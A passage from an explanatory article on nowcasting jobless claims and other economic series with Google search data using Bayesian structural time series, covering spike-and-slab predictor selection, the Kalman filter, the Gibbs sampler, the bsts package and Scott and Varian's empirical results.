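Suppose that in 60 percent of draws the regression contains only search term A and adds 10 thousand claims to this week's nowcast. In 30 percent it contains only term B and adds 6 thousand, and in the other 10 percent it is empty and adds nothing. The average contribution is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6 = 7.8$ thousand, with a standard deviation of 3.2 thousand across draws. The interval around the nowcast should include this uncertainty about the choice of predictors. A forecaster who kept only the most probable model would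 add 10 thousand and leave that uncertainty out. The ordinary lasso has the same shortcoming, as Brodersen and colleagues point out, because it selects one set of predictors.

Scott and Varian justify the averaging with a proof by David Madigan and Adrian Raftery that an average over models does no worse than the best single one. This guarantee depends on the prior. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) stress in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* that averaging is optimal if one believes the prior probabilities assigned to the models, and equal probabilities for every predictor can be hard to believe when many predictors are near-copies of one another.

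### Correlated predictors

Search terms often come in near-copies, such as "unemployment office" and "unemployment offices." Barbieri and colleagues show that under the g-prior the evidence is the same however many copies of a predictor a model contains. Suppose again that each term has a prior probability of 0.01 and that $B = 30$ for any model with at least one copy. A single term then has an inclusion probability of 0.23. With two copies, each has an inclusion probability of 0.19, and the probability that at least one is included is 0.38. With ten copies, these probabilities are 0.08 and 0.76.

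Copies of a predictor split the inclusion probability, so an analyst who looks at them one at a time could dismiss the strongest signal in the data. Many analysts keep the predictors whose inclusion probabilities are at least 0.5. Barbieri and colleagues confirm that this rule gives the best single model for prediction when predictors are uncorrelated, but with exact copies the relevant figure is the probability that the model includes at least one of them. In their 2013 slides, Scott and Varian reported that 61 percent of draws for retail sales included at least one of 24 automobile categories.

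Copies also inflate the joint probability before any data come in. With a prior probability of 0.01 for each of 24 categories, the chance that at least one is in the regression is 21 percent. A subject that Google divides into many categories therefore has a higher prior probability of being represented than one that it leaves whole. Dilution priors remove this advantage by splitting one predictor's prior probability among the group, so ten copies would get about 0.001 each instead of 0.01. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) recommends doing this only for predictors with correlations of about 0.9 or more. The original BSTS gives every predictor the same prior probability by default, though an analyst can supply a separate value for each.

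When two correlated predictors each carry some information of their own, including the first can keep the second out of the model. In Malsiner-Walli and Wagner's formula for this case, the exponent is multiplied by $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A coefficient large enough to give $B = 30$ for an uncorrelated predictor gives odds of about 22 to 1 against including a predictor whose correlation with the first is 0.9. Slabs that treat the coefficients as independent make it easier for the second predictor to enter. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner suggest independent slabs when missing a useful predictor would be the worse mistake, and the g-prior when false positives would be.

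This matters much more for interpretation than for the nowcast. If two terms move together almost perfectly, draws that include one give nearly the same figure for this week as draws that include the other.

### Fixed and drifting coefficients

So far each coefficient has had one value for the whole sample, which is also the default in bsts. That is a strong assumption for search data. Suppose one applicant in ten searched for "unemployment office" at first, and two in ten did years later. Each search would then correspond to half as many claims as before. A fixed coefficient would fall between the two values, too low for the early years and too high for the recent ones, although the drifting level would absorb part of the error.

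The alternative is to let each coefficient follow a random walk, like the level:

$$\beta_{j,t+1} = \beta_{j,t} + \eta_{j,t}, \qquad \eta_{j,t}\sim N(0,\sigma_{\beta_j}^2).$$

Each drifting coefficient needs its own entry in the state, so with 100 of them the state for weekly claims would grow from 54 entries to 153. The Kalman filter's computation grows with the square of the state's size, so it would be about eight times as great. Spike-and-slab selection also covers only the fixed coefficients, so the analyst has to choose by hand which coefficients drift. Scott and Varian advise allowing only a few, especially in small samples.

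Letting coefficients drift also makes their estimates less precise. Suppose a predictor alternates between +1 and −1, and its coefficient is modeled as drifting each week by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. However long the series, the estimate of the current coefficient is only as precise as an estimate of a fixed coefficient from about ten weeks of data, because older weeks carry little information about its present value. If the coefficient is in fact constant, this loss of precision brings no benefit. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) describes the loss as considerable and proposes priors that pull the drift variances toward zero, so that the data can be used to distinguish drifting, constant and negligible coefficients.

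Drift in a predictor's coefficient also widens the nowcast interval. One week of drift adds $x_t^2\sigma_\beta^2$ to the forecast variance, so a predictor four standard deviations above its mean adds 16 times as much as a predictor one standard deviation above. Search volumes reach such extremes at the start of a recession, when a search-based nowcast is most useful.

Other forecasting research gives some support to fixed coefficients when there are many predictors. *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) compared models that forecast several economic series from their joint past, and found that constant coefficients did better as the number of series grew. Drift in a small model may partly compensate for missing variables. According to *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions* (2020), how well drifting coefficients forecast depends largely on how much movement the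 analyst allows. For a nowcast with a hundred candidate search terms, fixed coefficients seem the sensible default, with drift for one or two terms whose meaning has plausibly changed.

### The objection from coincidence

Searching hundreds of series for ones that move with jobless claims will turn up some that do so by chance. When Scott and Varian gave BSTS a full set of categories for predicting retail sales, the most important predictor was "Scientific Equipment."

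If 100 candidate predictors are all unrelated to the series, the probability that any of them reaches a $t$ of 4 is below 1 percent, and even one that did would have an inclusion probability of only 0.23 under the default settings. But the candidates have often already been selected from a larger pool. In several examples, Scott and Varian took their 100 candidates from Google Correlate, which returned the search queries most highly correlated with a series. Among a million unrelated queries, about 63 would reach a $t$ of 4 by chance. A prior inclusion probability of 1/100 adjusts for the 100 candidates but not for the queries that Google Correlate had already rejected.

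Many spurious correlations have a common cause, such as a shared season. The ten search queries most correlated with the FBI's background checks on gun buyers included "bread" and "baking" along with several makes of gun, because hunting season begins around Thanksgiving in many states. With a seasonal component in the model, the best predictor by far was "gun stores," which had ranked only 36th by raw correlation. Omitting a trend can also make predictors look more useful than they are. When Scott fitted US recession dates without a local level, most of the economic indicators had higher inclusion probabilities than when he included one. Recessions persist for months, so a model that treats each month as independent greatly overstates the evidence.

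Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, tested selection by adding two columns of random numbers to each of five economic data sets. In one data set, the random columns appeared in 2 and 4 percent of draws. In two others they appeared in 12 to 21 percent, and in the remaining two the method did poorly at recognizing them as irrelevant. Fava and Lopes used a prior from a 2020 paper by the nowcasting researcher Giannone and co-authors, which concluded that economic data seldom point to a small set of predictors. That prior lets the data determine both the inclusion probability and the width of the slab. If the slab becomes narrow, a useless predictor can enter with a coefficient near zero and almost no penalty.

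The original BSTS fixes both quantities, and its wide default slab would keep nearly all such noise out. If many predictors each carry a little information, however, the default would discard most of them, and economists still disagree about how often that is the case. Fava and Lopes also looked at the coefficients, which is useful with any version of the prior. In a finance data set, two predictors had similar inclusion probabilities, 46 and 53 percent, but the first had a coefficient that was positive about half the time, while the second had one clearly away from zero.

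Scott and Varian answer the objection by saying that some predictors obviously belong in the regression, others obviously don't, and averaging can deal with the rest. Setting $\pi_j = 0$ in the prior excludes a predictor whatever the data show, and setting $\pi_j = 1$ keeps it in every draw, although the data still determine its coefficient. Values in between make inclusion depend on both the prior and the data. If "unemployment office" starts at 0.5 and "bread" at 0.01, and both have a Bayes factor of 30, their posterior inclusion probabilities are 0.97 and 0.23.

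Using judgment about which predictors are plausible is reasonable, but it brings back some of the hand-picking that the method was supposed to replace. It also works best before anyone has seen the results. A forecaster who waits for the model's list and then removes whatever looks implausible will drop "Scientific Equipment" but keep predictors that correlate only by chance and happen to look sensible.

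## How is the model fitted, and how does a fit become a nowcast?

The level, slope, seasonal effects, coefficients and variances are all unknown, and the estimate of each depends on the others. A forecaster who knew the coefficients could subtract the effect of searches from jobless claims and estimate the level from the remainder, while one who knew the level and seasonal effects could subtract those and estimate the coefficients by ordinary regression on the search terms.

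The Gibbs sampler uses both facts. It starts from guesses for all the unknowns, then draws new values for one group from their distribution given the data and the current values of the rest. It does the same for each group in turn and repeats the cycle. After many rounds, its draws come from the joint posterior of all the unknowns.

### One round of the sampler

In the slides by Scott and Varian, one round has four steps:

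1. Draw the state for every week, given the data and the current parameters.
2. Draw the variances of the level, slope and seasonal shocks, given the state.
3. For each candidate predictor in turn, draw whether it is in the regression, given the state and the other predictors now included.
4. Draw the noise variance and the coefficients of the included predictors.

Given a draw of the state, the time-series variances and the regression parameters are independent, so the sampler can treat them as separate, fairly easy problems.

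The early rounds still depend on the starting guesses, so the functions in the bsts package discard roughly the first tenth of a run by default. Successive draws also resemble each other, so 1,000 rounds contain less information than 1,000 independent draws would. Scott reported that 1,000 rounds took about 20 seconds for a model of jobless claims with a trend and a 52-week seasonal pattern.

### The Kalman filter

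To draw the state, the sampler needs estimates of it, which come from the Kalman filter. The filter is easiest to follow in the local level model with a regression. Let $z_t = y_t - \beta^{\top}x_t$ be the published figure net of the regression. Before the figure for week $t$ comes out, the filter has a predicted level $a_t$ with variance $P_t$. It then computes

$$K_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad m_t = a_t + K_t\,(z_t - a_t), \qquad C_t = (1-K_t)\,P_t,$$

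$$a_{t+1} = m_t, \qquad P_{t+1} = C_t + \sigma_u^2.$$

The gain $K_t$ is the share of the forecast error that is added to the estimate of the level. The new estimate is $m_t$, with variance $C_t$. The prediction for next week's level is also $m_t$, but its variance is larger by $\sigma_u^2$ because the level will take another random step.

Suppose that claims are in thousands, the noise variance is 200 and the level variance is 100. If the filter starts with a very large variance for the level, the first gain is about 1 and the first estimate is almost equal to the first figure. The next gains are 0.6, 0.52 and 0.51, and they soon settle at 1/2. At that point the predicted level has a variance of 200, so the gain is 200/(200 + 200). The update halves the variance to 100, and the next step adds 100, returning it to 200.

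With a constant gain of 1/2, repeated substitution gives

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}z_t + \tfrac{1}{4}z_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{8}z_{t-2} + \dots$$

These are the weights of exponential smoothing, and the gain follows from the ratio of the two variances, $q = \sigma_u^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$:

$$K = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ the gain is 1/2. For $q = 0.01$ it is about 0.1, and the latest seven figures together have only half the total weight.

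Suppose the predicted level for last week was 300 and the department published 318. The regression on searches accounted for 8 of that, leaving 310. The forecast error is 10, and half of it goes into the level, which becomes 305. If this week's searches add 10, the nowcast is 305 + 10 = 315.

The forecast's variance is the sum of 100 for uncertainty about last week's level, 100 for this week's level shock and 200 for the noise. The total is 400, so the standard deviation is 20 and a 95 percent interval runs from about 276 to 354.

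The full model works the same way, with matrices in place of single numbers and a separate gain for each entry in the state. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Point Forecasts* that the filter is exact when the errors are normal. That holds for given parameter values, but these are unknown, so the Gibbs sampler is used to estimate them.

### Drawing a whole history

The filter's estimate for a given week uses only the figures up to that week. Later figures are informative too, because a high figure this week makes it more likely that the level was already rising last week. The sampler needs a draw of the whole history based on all the figures.

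One way to draw the level for every week is to filter forwards and then sample backwards. The sampler first draws last week's level from the filter's distribution for that week, which has mean 305 and variance 100. Suppose it draws 308. For the week before, the filter estimated 300, also with variance 100. The level changes between the two weeks by a random step of variance 100, so the drawn 308 is equally strong evidence about the earlier level. Combining the two gives a distribution with mean 304 and variance 50. The sampler draws from this distribution, then repeats the process for each earlier week back to the start of the series.

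Scott and Varian use a faster method by the statisticians James Durbin and Siem Jan Koopman. It works because, when errors are normal, the uncertainty about the state does not depend on the particular values of the data. The sampler simulates an artificial series from the model, along with its true state. It then estimates that state from the artificial data and records the estimation errors. Adding these errors to the estimate from the real data produces a valid draw of the state. For example, if the artificial level in the final week is 250 and its estimate is 238, the error is 12. If the estimate of the real level is 305, the draw is 305 + 12 = 317.

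### Drawing the variances

With a complete history in hand, the shocks are no longer hidden. Each level shock is the change in the level minus the previous slope, and the sampler adds up their squares:

$$SS_u = ss_u + \sum_{t=2}^{n}(\mu_t - \mu_{t-1} - \delta_{t-1})^2, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} \sim \mathrm{Gamma}\!\left(\frac{df_u+n-1}{2},\, \frac{SS_u}{2}\right).$$

The prior supplies $df_u$ and $ss_u$, and the mean of the Gamma distribution is its first parameter divided by its second. With 100 weeks, a weak prior and squared shocks that average 100, the draws of $1/\sigma_u^2$ center on 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 14 percent of that value. The next round starts from a different variance and produces a different history, so the uncertainty across the whole run is larger. The sampler draws the slope and seasonal variances the same way.

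### Choosing predictors within a round

Subtracting the drawn level and seasonal effect from each published figure leaves $\tilde{y}_t = \beta^{\top}x_t + \varepsilon_t$, a plain regression under the spike-and-slab prior. For a subset of predictors $\gamma$, the posterior probability is

$$p(\gamma \mid \tilde{y}) \propto p(\gamma)\; \frac{|\Omega_\gamma^{-1}|^{1/2}}{|X_\gamma^{\top}X_\gamma + \Omega_\gamma^{-1}|^{1/2}}\; S_\gamma^{-(df+n)/2}.$$

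$S_\gamma$ is mainly the sum of squared errors left after fitting the subset, so a subset that fits well scores higher. The ratio of determinants penalizes larger subsets, by a factor of about 1/100 per predictor with 100 observations and the default settings.

The sampler goes through the candidates one at a time and computes this score with the predictor in and with it out. It then includes the predictor with a probability equal to the score with it in, divided by the sum of the two scores. Suppose the regression is empty, there are 100 candidates and the expected model size is 1. A predictor that would cut the squared errors by 10 percent enters about 2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a cut of 15 percent and 88 percent for a cut of 20 percent.

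The formula contains no coefficients because Scott and Varian integrated them out, along with the noise variance, so the score averages over all the values these could take. If the sampler instead conditioned on the current coefficients, it could never add or drop a predictor, because one with a coefficient of zero would have to stay out of the regression and one with a nonzero coefficient would have to stay in.

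The step takes little computation because the determinants and $S_\gamma$ involve only the predictors in the subset. Computation grows roughly with the cube of the matrix's size. Testing whether to add a fourth predictor requires a 4 × 4 matrix, while a regression on all 100 candidates would require a 100 × 100 matrix and about 15,000 times as much work. The sampler repeats the test for all 100 candidates in every round, so it stays fast only if most of them are excluded most of the time.

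Because the sampler tests one predictor at a time, it is slow to switch between near-identical ones. Suppose the data overwhelmingly support including one of two identical search terms, and each has a prior inclusion probability of 0.01. To switch, the sampler must usually add the second copy before it drops the first, which happens about once in 100 rounds. A run of 1,000 rounds would switch about ten times, so the reported inclusion probability of each copy could easily be 0.35 or 0.65 when the correct value is 0.5. The package also offers an alternative method, orthogonal data augmentation, which adds artificial observations that make the predictors uncorrelated and so simplify the choice among them.

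The round ends with the noise variance and the coefficients:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2} \sim \mathrm{Gamma}\!\left(\frac{df+n}{2},\frac{S_\gamma}{2}\right), \qquad \beta_\gamma \sim N\!\left(\tilde{\beta}_\gamma,\; \sigma_\varepsilon^2 V_\gamma\right),$$

where $V_\gamma = (X_\gamma^{\top}X_\gamma + \Omega_\gamma^{-1})^{-1}$ and $\tilde{\beta}_\gamma$ is close to the least-squares estimate when the slab is wide. All other coefficients are zero, and the next round's filter uses the new values.

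### From draws to a nowcast

Each round that the forecaster keeps is a complete version of the model, with a last level, a set of variances and a set of coefficients. To turn it into a nowcast, the software moves the state forward one week, then adds random noise and the effect implied by this week's searches. The table shows four such draws, in thousands of claims, for the example above.

| Last week's level | Level shock | Search effect | Noise | Simulated claims |
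|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | −4 | 10 | 9 | 326 |
| 298 | 12 | 10 | −17 | 303 |
| 305 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 329 |
| 309 | −9 | 6 | −2 | 304 |

The average is 315.5. With a thousand draws instead of four, the simulated figures trace out the predictive distribution, the model's probability distribution for the figure not yet published:

$$p(y_{n+1} \mid y, x_{n+1}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p\!\left(y_{n+1} \mid \alpha_n^{(i)}, \theta^{(i)}, x_{n+1}\right).$$

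$M$ is the number of draws, $\alpha_n^{(i)}$ is the last state in draw $i$, and $\theta^{(i)}$ contains that draw's parameters. The mean is the usual nowcast, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form the default interval.

In the earlier example, averaging over terms A and B gave a search effect of 7.8 thousand, so with a level of 305 the nowcast is 312.8. Uncertainty about the choice of predictors raises the standard deviation only from 20 to 20.2. But if searches surge and every effect is four times as large, the nowcast becomes 336.2 and the standard deviation 23.7. Uncertainty about the size of the coefficients also adds more to the standard deviation during a surge. The interval therefore widens when searches have the most influence on the nowcast, as it should.

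The package's predict function does this simulation. According to R Documentation's *Prediction for Bayesian Structural Time Series*, the forecaster must supply the predictors for the period to be estimated, and the software assumes that this period comes right after the last one in the fit. The forecaster can also pass in newer data, which the function filters to update the state without estimating the parameters again. A forecaster could do this every Thursday and refit only once a month or so.

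### Figures that are not yet published

The Kalman filter handles a missing value in the target series by skipping the update for that week and carrying the level forward with more uncertainty. In the running example, the nowcast for the seventh week without official claims, as in the 2025 shutdown, would have a standard deviation of 31.6 instead of 20. The search data would still raise or lower the nowcast.

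Missing predictors are a harder problem because the bsts function allows gaps in the target but not in the predictors, as Scott notes in the manual. The function therefore can't use "jagged edge" data directly. For example, someone nowcasting second-quarter GDP in early June from monthly indicators has April's figures but only some of May's, and June has barely begun. There are several ways around this.

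The simplest way to handle a partly observed quarter is to turn each indicator into one quarterly number based on whatever is available, such as the April value alone. The model should then be fitted the same way, using only the first month of every past quarter. Otherwise the coefficients are estimated from three-month averages, which are smoother than a single month, and the nowcast will overreact to April.

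A forecaster can instead use the last published value of a late indicator as a lagged predictor. In bsts the forecaster must build the lags by hand, because the software pairs each target value with the predictors in the same row. The forecaster can also give each month of the quarter its own column and coefficient, as in the unrestricted mixed-frequency regression that researchers have used for US GDP. Columns for months without data stay out of the model until the data arrive.

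A third approach is to forecast the missing months with a small model for each indicator and then average over the full quarter. But bsts treats the filled-in values as known, so its intervals are too narrow. The forecaster can correct this by simulating many versions of the missing months, producing a predictive distribution for each, and pooling the distributions.

The package also includes bsts.mixed, a function for mixed-frequency data that models the target at the faster frequency. For monthly sales and weekly predictors, it treats weekly sales as unobserved and uses a running total, called the Harvey cumulator, to make them add up to the published monthly total. For example, if weeks end on Fridays, March 2003 contains four full weeks and three days of a fifth. If sales are 70 every week, the March total is 4 × 70 + (3/7) × 70 = 310, and the other 40 from the fifth week counts toward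 April.

This method uses the weekly timing of the predictors, which averaging would discard, but it needs a target that adds up over time. GDP in dollars qualifies, unlike its growth rate, which doesn't add up exactly. Late data remain a problem, so Scott advises using predictors at lags long enough to cover the rest of the period. The method can also be unstable. The manual's example puts an upper limit on the standard deviations to help "keep the MCMC from flying off to infinity" (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of simulation methods that includes the Gibbs sampler).

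In principle, the cleanest solution is to treat the indicators as outcomes, like the target, because the filter can skip missing outcomes. Dynamic factor models do this, as does mbsts, Scott's multivariate version of BSTS, though he labels its code experimental.

### What the package's one-step errors measure

While fitting a model, bsts records its one-step-ahead prediction errors, the differences between each week's figure and the model's prediction from earlier weeks. The package's comparison function plots the running total of the absolute errors for each model, so an analyst can see when one model predicts better than another as well as which has the smallest total error.

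In *Prediction Errors*, a help page for the package, Scott explains that by default the level in each prediction depends only on earlier data, but the parameters are fitted to the complete series. The errors therefore differ from those of a forecaster working week by week. An error for October 2008, for example, uses coefficients and a choice of search terms that already reflect the whole recession. The same is true of the consumer sentiment nowcasts in Scott and Varian's 2015 chapter, as they acknowledge.

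In an ordinary regression with 100 observations and five coefficients, the average squared error is about 5 percent below the true noise variance in the sample and about 5 percent above it on new data. The in-sample RMSE is therefore about 5 percent lower than the RMSE of real forecasts. Searching through many candidate predictors can widen the gap, although the spike-and-slab prior limits this by keeping most of them out of the model.

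The bias also tends to favor models that include search data. A model with only a trend and a seasonal pattern has four variances to estimate, so fitting it to later data lowers its errors little. When a hundred search terms are added, later data can lower the errors much more. Analysts most often use the default errors to compare models with and without search data, and Scott used them to compare three claims models.

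To hold data out, the analyst sets one or more cutpoints. For each cutpoint, the software refits the model to the data up to that week and computes the errors for later weeks. The state keeps updating after the cutpoint, but the parameters stay fixed. A single cutpoint therefore shows how a model performs without re-estimation, possibly for years. To imitate a forecaster who refits every week, the analyst needs a cutpoint for every week and should keep only the first error after each. At 20 seconds per fit, 300 weeks would take about 100 minutes.

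Errors from calling predict on a block of held-out weeks are a poor guide to the accuracy of a nowcast made one week after the last official figure. One example in the documentation fits the model to the first 402 weeks of claims and then predicts the remaining 54 at once, using each week's searches but no claims after week 402.

Cutpoints keep later data out of the sampler, but not out of earlier steps in the analysis. If an analyst chose the candidate search terms by their correlation with the full series, as Google Correlate did, the test already uses information from the held-out weeks.

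The errors can also show whether the intervals are right. The package can divide each error by its predicted standard deviation, and if the model is sound, about 5 percent of the results should lie beyond ±2. Runs of errors with the same sign suggest that the level adjusts too slowly. For data with outliers or sudden jumps, Scott offers versions of the model with Student's $t$ errors, which make extreme values more likely than normal errors do. Using them in the noise stops a single odd week from moving the level much, and using them in the trend lets the level jump when a shift is real. The choice matters for claims because if claims jump from 300 to 500 and stay there, a filter with a gain of 1/2 and no predictors forecasts only 400 for the next week.

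### Versions and Python alternatives

Scott (2025) released version 0.9.11 of bsts, which requires R 4.5.0 or later, on September 5. R Observatory's *bsts* lists 20 releases since June 2014 and shows that 0.9.11 was still the current version on October 18, 2026.

The closest match in Python is a Gibbs sampler in TensorFlow Probability, a Google library for statistical modeling. Its function *tfp.experimental.sts_gibbs.build_model_for_gibbs_fitting* builds a model with a local level or local linear trend, optional seasonal components and an optional spike-and-slab regression. The sampler accepts missing values in the target series. But all predictors share the same prior inclusion probability, so an analyst can't give "unemployment office" a higher one than "bread". The sampler is in the library's experimental section, and its documentation dates from November 2023.

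Most other Python packages in this area estimate the effect of an intervention. *TFP CausalImpact*, by Carroll, Moore and colleagues, adapts Google's R package for that purpose to TensorFlow Probability. A newer package, bsts-causalimpact, has a sampler written in the programming language Rust. Its PyPI description, *CausalImpact for Python with Rust Gibbs sampler (R-compatible)*, reports that its effect estimates were within 3 percent of the R version's in tests and that it ran 11 to 31 times as fast. With 1,000 observations and no predictors, it took 0.07 seconds, while the R version took 2.1 seconds.

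Such a package can produce a nowcast, but its defaults are poorly suited to one. In bsts-causalimpact, the prior guess for the level's movement is only 0.01 standard deviations of the series per period, with the weight of 32 observations. The expected $R^2$ is 0.8, with the weight of 50 observations, whereas the original BSTS default is 0.5 with almost no weight. If the data followed these guesses, the filter's gain would be about 0.02, so the level would absorb only about 2 percent of each forecast error. That is reasonable for a stable series before an advertising campaign but far too slow for jobless claims at the start of a recession.

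PyMC, a general-purpose Bayesian library for Python, has a newer state-space module, which PyData Berlin's tutorial *A Beginner's Guide to State Space Modeling* (2025) introduces. CausalPy's *StateSpaceTimeSeries* builds on that module and has settings for the trend and the seasonal pattern, but none for selecting predictors. An analyst with a hundred candidate search terms would have to add predictor selection.

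## What did the first nowcasts with search data show?

In work from 2013 to 2015, Scott and Varian tried the model on US initial unemployment claims, retail sales, consumer sentiment and background checks on gun buyers. All the data run from 2004 to 2012, so they cover only one recession, and most of the benefit of search data for unemployment claims and retail sales comes from that recession.

### Initial claims

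For initial claims, Scott and Varian took their 100 candidate predictors from Google Correlate. They set the expected model size to 3, so the spike-and-slab prior gave each query a 0.03 chance of being in the regression. Five queries had posterior inclusion probabilities above 0.1. The last column shows the factor by which the data multiplied each query's odds of inclusion.

| Query | Inclusion probability | Increase in odds |
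|---|---|---|
| unemployment office | about 1 | too large to calculate |
| filing for unemployment | 0.94 | about 500 times |
| idaho unemployment | 0.47 | 29 times |
| sirius internet radio | 0.14 | 5 times |
| sirius internet | 0.11 | 4 times |

The first two are phrases that someone who had just lost a job might well type. Idaho is a stranger choice for a national series, since it has well under 1 percent of the US population. But a rare query can rank as high as a common one, because correlation depends only on the shape of a series.

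Sirius is a satellite-radio company, and its two queries almost certainly appear by coincidence. Model averaging limits the harm, because one query is included in only 14 percent of draws and the other in only 11 percent.

Scott and Varian then plotted the running total of absolute one-step-ahead errors for this model and for one with only a trend and a seasonal pattern. They concluded that search data were "not very helpful during normal times" but helped the model adapt quickly to the recession.

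The earlier example of claims that jump from 300 to 500 thousand shows why. Without search data, a filter with a gain of 1/2 misses by 200 thousand in the first week and 100 thousand in the second. If a surge in searches accounts for 150 thousand of the jump, the errors fall to 50 and 25 thousand. In an ordinary week, last week's figure is already close, so search data can improve the forecast only a little.

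The size of the gain is uncertain because this was not a test on unseen data. Scott and Varian appear to have fitted the coefficients to the whole period, as they did in their 2015 chapter. The shortlist was also made in hindsight, because Google launched Correlate in May 2011, almost two years after the recession ended.

A forecaster in early 2008 would have had only four calm years of data, in which searches had added little. The spike-and-slab prior might therefore have excluded "unemployment office" from most draws, so the model would have made little use of it when claims began to rise. Choi and Varian's earlier regression is better evidence that search data could have helped at the time, because its gain during the recession came from predicting weeks not yet used in the fit.

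Varian (2022), in *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, returned to the example with three models: one with no search data, one with all the candidate queries, and one with only 12 queries about unemployment, such as "michigan unemployment" and "unemployment filing". The three predicted equally well until the recession, after which both models with search data did better. Initial claims also became a test for rival methods, including the one in *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (2020).

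### Retail sales

The retail series is monthly, seasonally adjusted and excludes food services. Scott and Varian compared a model without search data with six that took their candidate predictors from Google Trends categories, a subset of those categories they judged economically relevant, or Google Correlate queries, each with and without seasonal adjustment. As with claims, the regression on searches accounted for most of the disruption in 2008 and 2009, so the trend could move smoothly.

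When the candidates were the 100 Correlate queries and the economically relevant categories, "Home Financing" had an inclusion probability of 0.98 and "Welfare & Unemployment" 0.80. These two aren't highly correlated with each other, but each has sudden movements at the right times. Scott and Varian concluded that strong partial correlations matter more than strong correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two series move together after the other predictors have explained what they can. A category that only repeats what the trend already shows is therefore unlikely to be included, even if it looks very similar to retail sales on a plot.

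Movie rentals and weight loss came next, ahead of anything to do with shopping. With the full set of categories, the top predictor was "Scientific Equipment", which is hard to trust as a guide to future spending in shops.

### Consumer sentiment and gun sales

Hand-picking search categories is as hard for the University of Michigan's sentiment index as for the Australian one that Choi and Varian studied. In their 2015 chapter, Scott and Varian first removed the seasonal patterns and trends from their 151 candidate categories, so that a category couldn't enter the model just because its searches were growing or peaked every December.

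"Financial Planning" appeared in almost every draw. Its top searches were for retirement accounts and the firms that manage them, such as "401k" and "schwab". "Investing", with searches such as "stock" and "gold price", came second and mostly had a negative coefficient. The "Energy" category probably reflects gasoline prices, which lower sentiment when they rise. Scott and Varian could not explain a fourth category, "Search Engines", but guessed that Google had filed some searches about the financial crisis there.

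The model's mean absolute error was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for a first-order autoregression, which predicts each month from the month before. Part of this improvement of about 14 percent may come from the model's more flexible trend rather than the search data. The coefficients and the seasonal adjustment both came from the whole sample, so they relied partly on later data that a forecaster working month by month would not have had.

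The reported gain is much larger for gun sales, where adding the query "gun stores" to a trend and a seasonal pattern cut the mean absolute error from 0.34 to 0.15. Scott and Varian label these errors in-sample, and the query came from a Correlate shortlist built on the same series, so the figures measure how well the model fits and are weak evidence of how well it would predict.

Their second run on the gun data is more persuasive about the choice of predictor. They gave the model 107 monthly observations and all 585 Google Trends categories, without preselecting categories by correlation. "Hunting & Shooting", the category most people would have picked, had an inclusion probability of 0.97, and the runner-up, "Adventure Travel", had only 0.09.

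### Coincidence and news

Varian's later results suggest that using judgment to exclude implausible candidates, as Scott and Varian proposed to avoid coincidental correlations, reduces accuracy only a little. The 12 unemployment queries alone were enough to predict claims more accurately than the model without search data. For a housing series, Varian found little difference in prediction error between using 148 commercial categories and using only nine about real estate.

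These results also weaken the case for automatic selection, at least where the relevant searches are obvious. A forecaster who can list a dozen sensible queries for jobless claims may gain little from automatically selecting from a hundred.

Varian also recommended using categories rather than exact queries, because a phrase can fall out of use while its category will probably remain. A category is less specific, though, and Google decides what goes into it.

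A plausible predictor can still mislead. In an interview for the Atlanta Fed's *New Data Sources* (2014), Varian warned that a headline about a jump in unemployment can lead people who still have jobs to search for "unemployment rate". Google Flu Trends, an earlier Google project that estimated flu cases from searches, became less accurate over time. Moon and Barlev (2026) attribute part of the decline to a similar problem, in which worried but healthy people looked up symptoms after hearing about an outbreak.

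A Chicago Fed article describes a way to reduce this effect by estimating the link between searches and unemployment claims with data from major hurricanes. Hurricanes put people out of work but prompt mostly searches about how to file a claim, while recessions also prompt searches out of general curiosity about unemployment.

Varian also warned in 2014 that Google had existed through only one clear-cut recession, a financial one. People might search differently in a recession caused by an energy shock or tight monetary policy.

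### How Google makes the index

Google rescales the Trends index for each download so that its highest value is 100. Suppose a term accounts for 30 of every million searches in a quiet week and 90 at its peak. The index shows 33 and 100. If a later crisis pushes the share to 180 per million, a new download shows 17 for the quiet week and 50 for the old peak, although the term's share of searches in those weeks has not changed.

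A forecaster therefore can't add this week's value to an old file. The old coefficients would apply to numbers on a different scale, and the contribution from searches would be half its proper size. It is safer to download the whole history again each week and refit the model. This is awkward for weekly data because the website provides weekly values only for periods of up to five years and monthly values for longer ones. Moon and Barlev join overlapping downloads by comparing their values in the shared period. With a one-year overlap, weekly data from 2004 to the end of 2026 would take six downloads.

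Google also rounds each value to a whole number, so after a large spike, shares that differ by several percent in quiet weeks can appear as the same number.

Repeated downloads of the same search data differ because Google draws a new random sample of searches each day. If the sample contains 100 searches for a term in a given week, chance will typically move the term's share by about 10 percent. With 10,000 searches, chance will typically move it by about 1 percent.

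This noise is another reason search data help mainly in recessions. If real interest in a term varies by about 10 percent from week to week in calm years, and the sampling noise is also 10 percent, then half the variance in the index is noise. A regression on those weeks would, on average, estimate only half the true coefficient. When searches double in a recession, the same noise is small compared with the change.

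Moon and Barlev measured the noise by downloading the same data on six different days and calculating the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the downloads agree perfectly and near 0 when they barely agree. The correlation averaged 0.95 for series with no zeros and 0.73 for series with up to 10 percent zeros. It averaged 0.06 for series with more than half zeros, which makes them too noisy to be useful.

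A zero in these data means too few people searched for the term to pass Google's privacy threshold, which Google does not disclose. The value for the same week can be zero in one download and high in the next. National data on a common phrase such as "unemployment office" should be fairly reliable, but a state-level series for a rare phrase could be mostly noise.

Averaging several downloads reduces the noise, but Google returns the same cached result for 24 hours (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025, *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*). A forecaster could collect about five samples between the end of a claims week and the official release, cutting the noise by a little more than half, but the nowcast would then be only hours ahead of the official number.

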